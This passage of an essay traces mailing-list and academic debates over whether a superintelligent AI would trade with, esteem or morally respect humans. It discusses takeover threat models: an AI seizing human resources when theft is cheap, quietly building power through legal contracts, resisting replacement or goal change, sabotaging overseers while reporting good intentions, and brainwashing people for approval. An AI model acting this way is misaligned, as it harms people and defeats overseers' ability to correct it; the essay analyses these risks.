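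Atkins protested that if this was true, every human being should work to stop anyone from ever building such a thing, and she asked what sort of person would build it. The others, she said, were assuming that the AI would become vastly superior almost overnight, would have no use for people, and would care only about survival and growth. Then, she wrote, "we wonder why there are technophobes in the world". She wasn't willing to believe that intelligent beings could come up with nothing better than survival of the fittest.

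Her protest doesn't refute Leitl, since a conclusion can be horrible and true. But it was sensible, because if trade can't protect people from a superintelligence, its builders need some other protection before they start, and Leitl hadn't offered any.

Jeff Davis, another subscriber, tried to answer Leitl with an example from ecology. He argued that a lion kills the weak members of a wildebeest herd and the stronger herd then challenges the lion, so even competition is a form of cooperation. But the wildebeest that are eaten don't benefit, even if the herd does. Earlier that day, Leitl had predicted that when two players share an environment and one is fitter, the other "is going to bite the dust".

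### Gains from trade and gains from theft

Leitl was wrong to say that an AI could gain nothing from dealing with people. Say an AI can do 100 units of research or inspect 20 bridges in an hour, while a person can do 1 unit of research or inspect 2 bridges. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 5 units of research for each bridge it inspects, while a person gives up only half a unit. If ten people inspect the 20 bridges, they give up 10 units of research and free the AI to do 100. Both sides are better off if the AI gives the people more than 10 of those units and keeps the rest. Economists call this comparative advantage, which means that both sides can gain when each does the work for which it gives up less than the other would, even if one side is better at everything.

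The AI might get most of the gain. In September 2000 another subscriber, Darin Sunley, wrote that you can't win a negotiation against something that rightly views you as a deterministic process, and Yudkowsky agreed. If the AI could predict the lowest offer the ten people would accept, it could give them 11 units and keep 89.

There is a bigger problem, which is that the example assumes the ten people are alive and own what they need to stay alive. A person's upkeep takes land, energy and materials. Suppose the AI could use one person's share of these to make 10 units a day of whatever it wants, while her work produces 3 units a day. If it pays her 1 unit, it gains 2 a day by trading. If it takes her resources, it loses the 2 and gains 10. Let *g* be its gain from trade, *r* the value of her resources to it, and *c* the cost it expects from taking them, through punishment, resistance or the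 loss of other partners. It does better to trade only if

*g* > *r* − *c*

With these figures, *c* must be more than 8 a day. Comparative advantage is a reason to expect *g* to be above zero, but it doesn't help us estimate *r* or *c*. Hanson's institutions are ways of keeping *c* high. Bostrom and Clemmensen thought a superintelligence could bring *c* close to zero by acting unnoticed or becoming too strong for anyone to punish.

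The same figures explain why Hanson worried about jobs. A person who owns only her labour can earn at most 3 units a day, while others will pay 10 for the resources she needs, so she could starve without anybody breaking the law. Peace based on property rights protects someone who owns the land and energy she lives on, because she can keep using them however little her work is worth. Everyone else would need a share of such property or someone's support.

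In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky responded to people who had told him that a community of selfish AIs would outcompete a community of Friendly ones, as capitalist countries had outdone communist ones. He answered that communist countries did badly at least partly because people didn't have the values they were supposed to have, a problem that AIs with a shared goal wouldn't face. If giving more resources to the most effective thinkers was the best way to reach the goal, the AIs could do so. They could imitate a market wherever a market worked well, and try arrangements that selfish beings can't use. In his view, trade is how evolution gets selfish creatures to cooperate at all, but selfishness isn't what makes the cooperation productive.

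If he was right, AIs with a common goal might cooperate with one another more easily than they could trade with people. Their cooperation would help people if the goal were Friendliness, but otherwise it would make Bostrom's tacit consensus more likely.

Yudkowsky distinguished two parts of friendship that usually go together in people. The first is getting along with others because they have something you want or could hurt you. Any intelligent agent dealing with rough equals would discover this strategy, even one that wanted to build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. The second is staying loyal to others even when it no longer benefits you. Humans probably evolved this loyalty because life is unpredictable and people prefer allies who won't desert them, but an AI would have it only if programmers put it there.

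The first kind of friendship would last only as long as AIs were too weak to wipe people out. Yudkowsky quoted Michael M. Butler's reminder that in Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, a classic study of repeated games, stable cooperation requires "rough parity between players". He saw no reason why programming an AI to be loyal to people who had treated it well should be easier than programming it to be Friendly unconditionally. A grateful AI might also "pension us off" with 1% of the galaxy and keep the rest, which he called a decent outcome but less than people could have had.

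### How far ahead would one AI get?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and their posts were later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very fast. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system, and amazed the computer world with a demonstration in 1968. It lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to dominating any industry. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a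 large community of builders and users.

He also argued that the gap between the best competitor and the rest grows when a design depends on a few crucial choices, or when early wins make later wins easier. The gap shrinks when information leaks, when rivals share standards, or when firms need inputs from one another. Early life seems to have wiped out every competing form of life. The first farmers and factory owners gained a much smaller lead, which Hanson thought was mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

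Yudkowsky accepted the list but expected AI to fall at the other end of it. He thought the world had already been taken over twice, first by the earliest life and later by human intelligence, and he didn't count farming or industry. He described three possible "landscapes" for a technology:

1. Progress is smooth, so nobody takes over, even if rivals keep their discoveries secret.
2. Progress is fairly steep, so one party pulls ahead if rivals keep secrets, but nobody does if they share.
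3. Progress has cliffs. Even after everyone has shared everything, the next discovery may let one party take over the world.

He thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the second and AI in the third. In his view, an unFriendly AI at the top of a cliff would have a simple choice. His table valued sharing technology and trading at 10 units to the AI, and taking over the universe at 1,000. He asked whether Hanson agreed that the AI would take over.

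Hanson answered that if "unfriendly" meant an AI that saw itself as in a total war, of course it would fight. But he argued that any new technology can look like a winner-take-all war, and that a total war exists whenever a substantial group believes in it, so people who talked about AI this way might bring one about. If Yudkowsky thought AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology, he needed a very good argument, and Hanson had not yet heard one.

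The figure of 1,000 in Yudkowsky's table is right if one AI has such a large lead that nobody can stop it, but the table doesn't show that an AI would get that lead, which was the point in dispute. Hanson's appeal to peace and property likewise doesn't show that there will be many close rivals. Both men could accept the inequality above and disagree only about *c*, which is high if takeoff is slow and there are many strong AIs, and low if takeoff is fast and there is only one. James Miller, an economist who joined the debate, suggested that they were partly talking about different periods. A long age of competing emulations might come first, as Hanson expected, followed by an intelligence explosion.

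Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which outcome to hope for. Hanson wanted many powers that depended on one another. Yudkowsky called such a future "obviously abhorrent" because agents able to attack one another would waste huge resources on defence and race to grab the rest of the universe, and nobody could stop the worst of them from torturing minds in private. He preferred a single decision-maker at the top, which could be a Friendly AI or a constitution enforced by a majority vote of uploaded minds.

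The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to Yudkowsky on Econlib in 2016, thought Hanson had won the argument about speed. Hanson's expectation of close rivals has held up reasonably well since then, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all among the leaders. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yudkowsky expected the sudden jump in ability to come when AIs take over the work of improving AI, and people did most of that work until recently.

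### Property and contracts for AIs

Hanson's 1996 proposal has returned as a proposal for law reform. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, base their case on human safety rather than AI welfare. They have in mind AIs that can plan strategically, have at least moderate power in the world, and have goals somewhat different from ours.

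Under present law, such an AI is its maker's property. If it shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI expects this and so has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to strike harder. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. The first two rows below show such a game, with payoffs made up for illustration. The third row adds trade worth 4 to each side.

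| What you do | Payoff if the other side is peaceful | Payoff if the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |
| Stay peaceful and trade | 7 | 0 |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI that can't trade with humans does better by attacking than by staying peaceful, whether or not the humans attack. Threatening it with punishment barely changes this, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off has little more to lose. Hanson's posts had recommended both giving AIs freedom and threatening to hunt them down. Salib and Goldstein fill a gap in those posts by showing that the threat works much better on an AI that has property and a future to lose.

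They don't think a right not to be switched off would be enough. Such a right makes the AI better off only by making people worse off, and people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew more capable. A treaty in which each side agreed not to destroy the other would fail too, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. People might, for example, promise an AI some computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Billions of such deals would give both sides more to lose from a war. In its summary of the proposal, the Institute for Law & AI points out that companies and nation-states already have rights of this kind.

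In the table, trade makes staying peaceful the best response to a peaceful opponent. But attacking is still the best response to an opponent who is about to attack, so fear alone could start a war that neither side wants, as Hanson described in 2008. If the payoff from attacking rises from 5 to 1,000, as in Yudkowsky's table, trade worth 4 makes no difference.

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than that, because its returns build up over time to an astronomical sum. But a long future also multiplies the returns from theft. For the person whose work brings the AI 2 units a day after her wages and whose resources are worth 10 a day, trade brings in 2*n* over *n* days, and seizure brings in 10*n* minus the losses from a war. The further ahead the AI looks, the smaller those losses are relative to the gains from seizure. A long future favours peace only if trading with her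 brings the AI more each day than her resources would without her. If she produced 15 units a day for the same wage of 1, trade would bring in 14 a day, and a patient AI would not seize her resources.

They argue that people may have something to sell for much longer than most expect, first because people may remain better at some valuable tasks, and then because of comparative advantage. The first reason is stronger, since someone who is better at a valuable task may well produce more than her upkeep costs. Comparative advantage ensures only that people can sell something, and the price may be far below what they need to live.

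Rights could also help an AI become too strong to need trade. In 1996 Clemmensen described what he would do as part of the first superintelligence. He would increase his intelligence, obtain a lot of money, order from machine tool manufacturers and hire people to build the first nanotechnology assemblers. After that he would no longer need the manufacturers or the people. An AI with contract and property rights could do all of this legally, except perhaps obtain the money. Each of its suppliers would make a profit.

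Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI governance, welcomed an early draft in a post also called *AI Rights for Human Safety*, saying it matched many of his own thoughts (Barnett 2024). Salib and Goldstein say the rights are "not a panacea" and identify many ways a catastrophic conflict could still happen. They see the rights as a foundation for legal duties, since a court can fine an AI that owns something. But people, or other AIs willing to act for them, would still have to be strong enough to collect the fine.

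## Would an AI that wanted status behave well?

According to the fifth argument for a kind machine, an AI that wanted esteem would help others, tell the truth and keep its word, because people earn much of their esteem in these ways. The desire for esteem can lead people to behave well even when no court or contract compels them. A plumber, for example, may come back and fix a leak for free because she wants her neighbours to think well of her. People could also still offer admiration after machines had become better than them at every job.

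Very few people on the Extropians and SL4 lists seem to have stated this form of the argument outright, so it is mostly a reconstruction. The clearest statement came in November 2025, when Keith Henson, a long-standing Extropian, forwarded an essay by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025), to two lists descended from the original Extropians list. Henson mentioned that the AI in his story "The Clinic Seed" has some human motives, chiefly a wish for "the good opinion of humans and other AIs". He had thought this a good idea, and he asked what might go wrong with it.

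Some posts from 2000 come close. Lorrey's AI helps people because it wants processing power and independence, not admiration. Leitl described how reputation works but denied that it would protect us. *Why would AI want to be friendly?* (Atkins, 2000) quotes Leitl's remark that intelligent players recognise those they have dealt with and keep a record of what they did. He thought that this makes such players more cooperative over time, but that "grossly unequal players" are exempt.

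### Rank and resentment

A wish for status is an evolved social motive, so on Yudkowsky's view a machine wouldn't develop it by itself. That is no objection to Henson, who put it there on purpose. But a wish for status brings other things with it, and those cause trouble.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky considered whether AIs would rebel. He argued that for millions of years, tribal politics strongly influenced who got the food and the best mates. Humans therefore evolved emotions that led them to notice exploitation, resent it, resent low rank, and overthrow and replace the tribal chief. An AI whose Friendliness had failed might still do things that people would call hostile, but he thought it "outright silly" to expect hidden, burning resentment from it. He guaranteed that even an AI bent on exterminating humanity wouldn't make speeches about how humans, like the dinosaurs, had had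 their time.

His guarantee covers an AI without human status motives, but Henson's AI has them. An AI could do most of the research at a laboratory while its owners collect the prizes. A person in that position might work harder to win recognition, sabotage the work, or try to take over the laboratory. People do all three for status, and the argument holds only if the AI does just the first.

A humanlike status-seeker might also deceive itself, like the would-be chief in Yudkowsky's story who honestly overrated himself. Such an AI could seize control and sincerely report that it meant well, so asking about its intentions would reveal nothing. Yudkowsky didn't expect this trait to appear by accident, even in an AI that somebody bred. The breeders would have to supply rivals to cooperate and compete with, chances to lie, and something that, like a face, gives away what its owner believes.

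Engineers might try to give an AI the wish for esteem without the rest of human nature. Yudkowsky considered a similar proposal about selfishness and thought it made things worse. He wrote that other instincts keep human selfishness within bounds, whereas a machine whose only goal was its own value would be selfish "like a bacterium is selfish". Human vanity is limited in a similar way, because a vain person also gets tired, loves her children and worries about looking ridiculous. A machine that wanted only admiration would have none of these limits.

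The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* quotes the rebellion passage and objects that nobody can sympathise with longings without having some, and that a being without longings very like ours "cannot be our friend". This may be true of friendship in the ordinary sense, but Yudkowsky had said that by "Friendly" he meant a way of behaving, which needn't come from a copy of the human instincts for friendship. An AI could also share our resentment of low rank, which is one of the most human longings, and be a worse friend because of it.

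### Whose good opinion?

The desire for esteem restrains an agent only while it values the opinion of those it could harm. Planters in the American South cared intensely about their honour, but this did little for the people they enslaved, because their honour didn't depend on what those people thought. Henson's phrase "and other AIs" leaves room for the same problem. If AIs admired one another for solving hard problems, and solving them took more energy than people could spare, an AI could raise its standing by taking energy that people needed.

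An AI that does value people's good opinion may find easier ways to get it than deserving it. Drexler's essay partly answers Henson's question by comparing the development of AI to the breeding of domestic animals. Developers select for what is useful and pleasing to people, so he doesn't expect a drive to survive or gain power to emerge by default. But he thinks selecting for pleasing people could also end in catastrophe, by damaging their judgement, abilities and values. He points to social media algorithms, which do what their makers selected them to do and have produced addiction and polarisation. Models that flatter their users are a milder example of this problem.

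### Would competition remove the wish for esteem?

Bostrom's paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) raises a different worry, that minds which care about esteem might not last. Much of what people value, such as humour, art, dancing and sport, may have evolved partly as a way to display ability. These displays are good evidence of ability because they use up time or energy that a weaker rival couldn't spare. Someone who can hunt all day and still compose songs in the evening must be doing well. Such displays were an advantage because potential mates and allies responded to them, and Bostrom asked what would happen if that advantage disappeared. In a future economy of uploads and AIs, minds that did nothing but work might outcompete those that also sang. A machine might prove its abilities with much less time and energy, for instance by letting a trusted auditor inspect its code.

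Small differences in growth are enough for this. Suppose that frugal agents multiply by 2.0 in each period and display-loving agents by 1.8, and that the frugal ones start as 1% of the population. After *n* periods the frugal share is

2.0ⁿ / (2.0ⁿ + 99 × 1.8ⁿ)

This comes to about 12% after 25 periods, 66% after 50 and 99.7% after 100. The number of display-loving agents keeps growing while their share falls. But if there is room for only a million agents in total, the number of display-lovers falls too, from 990,000 to about 338,000 after 50 periods and 2,600 after 100.

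The calculation makes the strong assumptions that the two rates never change, no agent switches type, and no authority interferes. The figure of 1.8 already includes the benefit of any customers or allies that display attracts. If display gained more resources than it used, the display-lovers would have the higher rate and the frugal agents would stay rare. The argument from esteem would still fail, because a machine with no interest in esteem could put on the same display as long as it brought a net gain, and stop when it didn't.

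Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world's political order, which could be a world government or a superintelligence. It would change the terms of competition so that agents who enjoy art, play and friendship could compete successfully. In the example, a tax that cut the frugal agents' rate from 2.0 to 1.8 would stop those agents' share from rising. The authority would have to cover the whole world, since agents in any untaxed region would outgrow everyone else.

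Bostrom told SL4 about the paper that autumn and said it had been half-written since 2001. In a reply that borrowed the paper's title, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Wilson (2004) called the paper insightful and answered several subscribers. One of them, Sebastian Hagen, had said that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading, and complained that Bostrom's proposal would penalise such minds and could make them much less efficient at solving problems. Wilson answered that if someone had dealt with the competition, being less efficient would only mean that things took longer, so "what's the hurry?" Hagen's plan also affects the arithmetic, because if display-lovers can convert themselves and some want to, the frugal share rises faster than the formula predicts.

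Hanson expected similar selection among emulations. In both cases, a builder who gave the first AIs a wish for esteem would still have to protect that wish against competition from those without it.

### Byrnes on the drive for approval

*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) proposes that the human wish for esteem comes from an innate drive, which Byrnes calls "Approval Reward". When somebody you like or look up to seems pleased while thinking about you, your brain rewards you, and when they seem displeased, it punishes you. The effect is stronger the more you like them and the more important they seem. Imagining their reaction has a similar but weaker effect. Byrnes suspects that some people imagine such reactions 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and experience the result as pride.

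On this account, the same drive produces both good behaviour and status-seeking. Suppose you bring your friend Zoe good news. Her pleasure rewards you, so you will want to help her again. If she is pleased just because you walked in, that rewards you too, and wanting more of it amounts to wanting prestige. If she admires honesty, you will enjoy being honest, and you may enjoy telling off a liar in front of her. Byrnes thinks Zoe's pleasure is the reward and any rise in your standing is incidental. He disagrees with those who think people do all this to gain prestige, but grants that both theories predict much the same behaviour.

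The drive also makes people hide problems, sugar-coat bad news and compete for credit, and it doesn't determine which norms they follow. Someone who admires ruthless people will take pride in being ruthless. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

A reader objected that approval could keep people punishing norm-breakers but couldn't have got them started, since at first nobody would know that honest people would like them for punishing liars. Byrnes agreed that something else must come first. For example, if two sisters want different dinners and their parents will buy only one, each makes the other's evening worse, and they may start treating each other as enemies. Onlookers learn that people who are angry at someone usually disapprove of what that person is doing. After that, a person can show a friend that she values honesty by getting angry at a liar.

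In Byrnes's theory, anger at enemies comes from separate drives, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights. He also thinks the wish to be feared has a different source from the wish to be admired. If he is right, engineers could install a wish for approval without most of the resentment that Yudkowsky described. Byrnes favours leaving the hostile drives out, though in 2025 he worried that an AI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training, to model other people's feelings. His theory depends on groups of neurons that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet identified.

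Would an AI have the drive at all? Byrnes takes up the question in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, also from 2025, and his answer depends on how people build it:

- Language models behave to some extent as if they had it, because they learn by imitating humans. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models grow more powerful. "Beats me," Byrnes writes of who is right. He doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence, so he leaves that argument to others.
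- Agents that learn from rewards, which is what he does expect, won't have it unless programmers write it into the reward, and nobody knows how to do that yet.
- An agent that simply maximises a fixed measure of how good the world is couldn't have it in any form that worked as it does in people.

The obvious shortcut for the second kind is to secretly reward a robot whenever it follows the rules. Byrnes thinks this would teach the robot to want someone to notice it following the rules, but leave it with a ruthless streak underneath. He argues that human approval works differently because the brain's reward system responds to a person's own thoughts and plans as well as to what other people see.

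### Approval and unequal power

Byrnes wants an AI to have something like a desire for approval, partly because he distrusts sympathy on its own. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he warns that a machine that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. If it also wanted their approval, it would have a reason to care that they objected.

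Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether a desire for status would still make an AI behave well if it had far more power than people, and he presents his doubts as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that a superintelligence that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. Byrnes is scrupulous about honesty, and when tempted to lie he pictures someone catching him, but a superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever catch. The optimist answers that people also try to be worthy in the eyes of Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash the cartoon character. He adds that Lee Kuan Yew had great power in Singapore for thirty years and stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee still had to consider voters and foreign governments, so his example is weak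 evidence about how a ruler whom nobody could remove would behave.

Byrnes concludes that pride in being honest or helpful can survive such an imbalance, but only if it develops in the right way. He compares two ways Bob might become a proud wine expert. Bob may admire wine experts and copy them, or he may love wine first and come to admire experts because of it. Byrnes doubts that the first way would work for an AI. If engineers make the AI want Hugh's approval, Hugh approves in every success it learns from, but the AI is honest in only some of them, so it will probably learn only to seem honest.

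Byrnes prefers to start by giving the machine a strong dislike of being confused, which he hopes would grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. Other people's esteem would then motivate it much less than in Henson's story, because it would mind falling short of its own standard even if nobody else knew. Byrnes admits that the plan is convoluted, and that he may like it because it describes his own temperament. He would still have the machine want some approval from real people, despite the risk of flattery and brainwashing, because it needs somebody to share its findings with.

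## Would greater intelligence bring better morals?

Byrnes would have to build a dislike of confusion into his machine before it could take pride in the truth. Some people on the lists thought a sufficiently intelligent machine wouldn't need such a dislike built in. They expected it to work out what was right, as it worked out everything else, and then do it.

This claim applies to any mind, however alien, but its supporters usually arrived at it by thinking about humans. The brightest people they knew or had read about were often curious, tolerant and opposed to cruelty, so they expected a far brighter mind to be even more so. Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post about a conference talk on the dangers of AI, contains a typical version of the argument, that an intelligent species wouldn't be evil, since even we try to save other species. In the September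 2000 thread on friendly AI, someone asked whether a machine's behavior would become unpredictable once it reached sentience. xgl replied that our idea of sentience comes mostly from human beings, the only example we have found.

The inference is weak even if bright people are kinder on average. Intelligence may only make an existing sympathy more effective, just as Yoshida and Man's simulated agent acted on its sympathy more effectively when it could see its partner's energy level. The pattern also has exceptions among humans. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

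### The exchange of December 1998

Yudkowsky (1998) gave the boldest defence of the claim on the Extropians list, though he didn't trust human nature at all. On 2 December 1998 he told Paul Hughes, another subscriber, that the human goal system was left over from hunter-gatherer tribes and served evolution's goals instead of ours. Anyone who put survival first, he wrote, was "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". He thought our goals might correspond to something real, as what we see usually corresponds to physical objects, and that choosing the wrong goal was like hallucinating.

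His case for building a superintelligence went like this:

1. Start with no goals at all.
2. Either at least one goal has real value or none does. If none does, it makes no difference what anyone chooses, so you can ignore that case.
3. Nobody knows which goals have value, but a superintelligence could probably find out, and would then act on the answer.
4. So the thing to do is to build a superintelligence.

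The second step is a piece of expected-value reasoning. Let *p* be the chance that something has real value, and *V*(*a*) the value of an action *a* if so. The action's score is

*p* × *V*(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0

Changing *p* multiplies every score by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order. Even someone who thinks *p* is one in a million should therefore act as if it were 1.

In January 1999 Yudkowsky gave three rules for this philosophy, which he called Externalism: morality is a fact independent of any observer, like the mass of a particle; nobody knows what it is; and since our instincts can't influence it, it is probably as strange as quantum physics. In the same thread he said that he didn't necessarily believe in objective morality, but that his best course was to act as if it existed. He also objected to giving an AI any of our own values. When Lorrey suggested telling an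 AI to pursue its own rational long-term self-interest, which according to libertarian theory would also keep it from infringing on others, Yudkowsky answered that you weren't supposed to tell the AI anything.

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, attacked the second rule on 4 December. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He argued that if we already know a few moral truths, rushing to build a superintelligence may not be right. He felt pretty sure that we ought to wait a year if doing so would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving the Singularity. He also didn't see why it mattered that our desire to survive came from evolution.

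Yudkowsky replied that he was at least 90% sure such torture was "not right", and would cheerfully shoot the torturer. But he feared that human morality was wrong as well as arbitrary, and he rewrote Bostrom's defence of it as a defence of the belief that the Earth is flat. He argued that if giving the people now alive a chance to survive was moral, the same reasoning would bind the superintelligences, so people could leave the matter to them. If morality didn't bind them, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying. He said that whether to wait a year would depend on how the wait affected the chance of a Singularity, and he thought delay was far more likely to make things worse because it gave humanity more time to wipe itself out.

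Bostrom thought one could learn something in advance by looking at clever people, some of whom are very wicked. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent being could recognise good and bad, but thought that whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on how altruistic it was. He concluded that its makers should build in strong moral drives and link them to a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

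On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that the makers would have to define "human", and that an overly rigid definition might keep people alive for billions of years while forbidding them to upload or even relieve their boredom. Errors in an AI's original goals would either cancel out or build up as it developed. He hoped an AI looking for correct answers would cancel them, but thought one with a fixed set of answers might end up anywhere. He gave built-in values a 1% chance of getting people into "paradise" where the alternative was extermination. Bostrom had said that, moral or not, we would want to make sure the machines were kind to us. Yudkowsky answered that doing so would be "every bit as immoral as torturing little children to death", and more certainly evil.

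The next day Bostrom (1998) set out his plan, which was to define a moral system that values our survival and our gradual change into posthumans, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. The definition wouldn't have to foresee every case, because the machine could work out how its makers had meant their moral terms to apply. They could also add safeguards, such as a clause letting humans and their descendants overrule other laws by democratic vote. If they got it wrong, he wrote, "then possibly we're fucked." He admitted that it might be slightly immoral to favour human survival, but said he wouldn't vote for a policy of engineering our own martyrdom. Keeping a few inefficient humans would sacrifice little in so large a universe, and would be "moral insurance" in case human life turned out to have great value.

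Bostrom was right about motivation. Yudkowsky's argument works only if there is a moral truth, a superintelligence would find it, and the superintelligence would then act on it. His comparisons with eyesight and the shape of the Earth support only the second of these claims. He seems to have based the third on the kind of machine he had in mind. In September 2000 someone on the list, apparently Yudkowsky, wrote that for a seed AI, thinking a goal ought to have a value of 37 is equivalent to having a goal with that value. Such a machine would follow its moral beliefs, but only because its programmers had designed it to.

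Dan Fabulich, another subscriber, had noticed the difficulty the day Yudkowsky replied. He asked why a superintelligence would leave its own trajectory for the correct one, when it could judge a new goal only by the standards it already had. Douglas Hofstadter had made the similar point that someone who follows a rule for breaking rules is still following a rule.

Even if Yudkowsky had been right about all three, people would have had little reason to feel safe, because he acknowledged that the moral truth might not require keeping them alive. He told Hughes that all that remained was to open the box and "find out if we live, or die rather than look". He later abandoned this position, and by 2001 *Creating Friendly AI* treated benevolence as dependent on the design.

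### Valuable to whom?

*Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Fabulich, March 1999) challenges the logic of the second step. It points out that "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" leave out a third possibility, that a goal can have value to one agent and not to anyone else. Fabulich wrote that his own goals were very real to him, whether or not they had objective value.

This changes the sum. Let *q* be the chance that value is relative to the agent, and *U*(*a*) the value of the action to the person choosing. If both kinds of value fit on one scale, the score becomes

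*p* × *V*(*a*) + *q* × *U*(*a*)

and the order of the scores now depends on *p* and *q*. Say that building the AI is worth 10 if there is an objective morality and −100 to Fabulich if there isn't, because the AI will break him down for spare parts. With *p* at 50% and *q* at 30%, the score is 5 − 30, or −25, and he shouldn't build it. The AI might correctly put a positive value on the same result. Fabulich's point was that two rational agents could then be in direct conflict without either being mistaken, so a cleverer machine would have no error of his to correct.

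Another subscriber in the thread concluded that any Power "which isn't you" was an unacceptable threat, and that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself.

Yudkowsky had dismissed subjective goals in an earlier thread, writing that "subjective" means "evolution is pulling my strings". But evolution also made our eyes, and he used eyesight as his model of contact with reality. He could answer that we can check our eyes against rulers and cameras but have nothing to check our moral sense against. That is as much a reason to doubt objective morality as to doubt the moral sense, and it doesn't affect Fabulich's claim, which was only that his goals mattered to him.

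### A machine that chooses its own motives

Loosemore's posts to SL4 in August 2005 try to get from understanding to kindness without any moral truth. Loosemore (2005), in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, imagines a seed AI made of an intelligence and a motivational system that determines what gives it pleasure. It starts with curiosity, because without that "it just lies in the crib and dribbles". The argument then runs as follows:

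1. The AI reads about motivation in humans and machines, inspects its own blueprint and finds nothing but curiosity. It has no morality and no compassion.
2. It realises that its pleasure in learning comes from a module, and wonders what other pleasures would be like. It can build new modules, so it could learn to enjoy anything, even making paperclips.
3. It therefore stops asking what feels good and asks what it would like to *become* pleasurable.
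4. It sees that the possible motives fall into two classes. Sentient beings are rare and fragile in a universe full of common junk. "Divergent" motives, such as axe-murdering, could take the AI over so completely that it sooner or later snuffed out all sentience. A "convergent" motive, compassion for sentient beings, would limit its later choices and prevent this.
5. It can't stay neutral, since an AI with no limits on its future motives might destroy sentience through negligence.
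6. It understands that its own thinking is a product of the sentient beings who came before it, so it sides with them and gives itself compassion.

The AI would then shut down all its rivals until it could redesign their motives too. Loosemore thought that an AI with violent motives would face the same choice and switch those motives off. An AI that never became lucid enough to see the choice was, in his view, not on its way to superintelligence, and would thrash about in the laboratory until someone turned it off.

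Another subscriber, Brian Atkins (not Samantha Atkins, who argued with Leitl), had already objected to an earlier version. He wrote that understanding your own mind doesn't automatically make you want to reform it. He asked where in its processing an AI that wants only to make paperclips would decide to override that goal, and answered, "It simply won't, because that isn't what it wants."

Loosemore answered with an example from his own life. He sometimes shouted at his son under stress and regretted it afterwards, and he said he would switch off his anger for good if he could. He hadn't grown a new motivation module to produce this wish, so he concluded that it came from "pure self-knowledge".

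This doesn't answer Atkins. Loosemore regrets shouting because he loves his son, or at least wants to be a patient father. He didn't need a new module because an existing one was already motivating him. If he felt only the anger and not the love, it is hard to see why even an excellent theory of anger would make him want to be rid of it.

The same problem arises when the AI makes its choice. Loosemore says it has "no criteria either way" but will be "slightly inclined" towards compassion, and an inclination is a criterion. Sorting motives into convergent and divergent by whether sentience survives also applies a criterion. Somebody else could sort them by whether paperclips survive, and a mind with no preferences would have no reason to choose one sorting over the other.

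Loosemore could have made more use of curiosity, the one criterion his AI has. A curious mind has a reason to keep sentient beings around, because there is much more to learn from a city than from the same mass of rock. But it might learn most by experimenting on the city's inhabitants. It would also have a reason to refuse compassion, because compassion is supposed to limit its future experiments with its own motives.

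Loosemore was right that reflection can change a mind that has several motives. People quit drinking because they care more about something else, and an AI that already had some compassion might strengthen it and remove whatever interfered with it. But reflection can also weaken compassion. An ambitious man may train himself out of pity for much the same reason that Loosemore wanted to be rid of anger.

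Loosemore presented all of this as a slight tendency, not a law of nature. His 2014 paper makes a different argument, that an intelligent machine would know its own reasoning was fallible.

### From park benches to paperclips

Bostrom had described a machine with a pointless goal three months before his exchange with Yudkowsky. In his contribution to Hanson's debate on Vinge, he wrote that it was a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and adopt some worthy goal. He argued that this tendency was at most a law of human psychology, and that a superintelligence might have no purpose except to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. The only thing he found implausible about such a machine was that anybody would choose to build it.

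Five years later, Bostrom (2003) used paperclips instead of park benches as the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and explained how such a machine could come about. A well-meaning team could make a big mistake in the machine's goal system, and the machine would then turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It would resist any attempt to change its goal.

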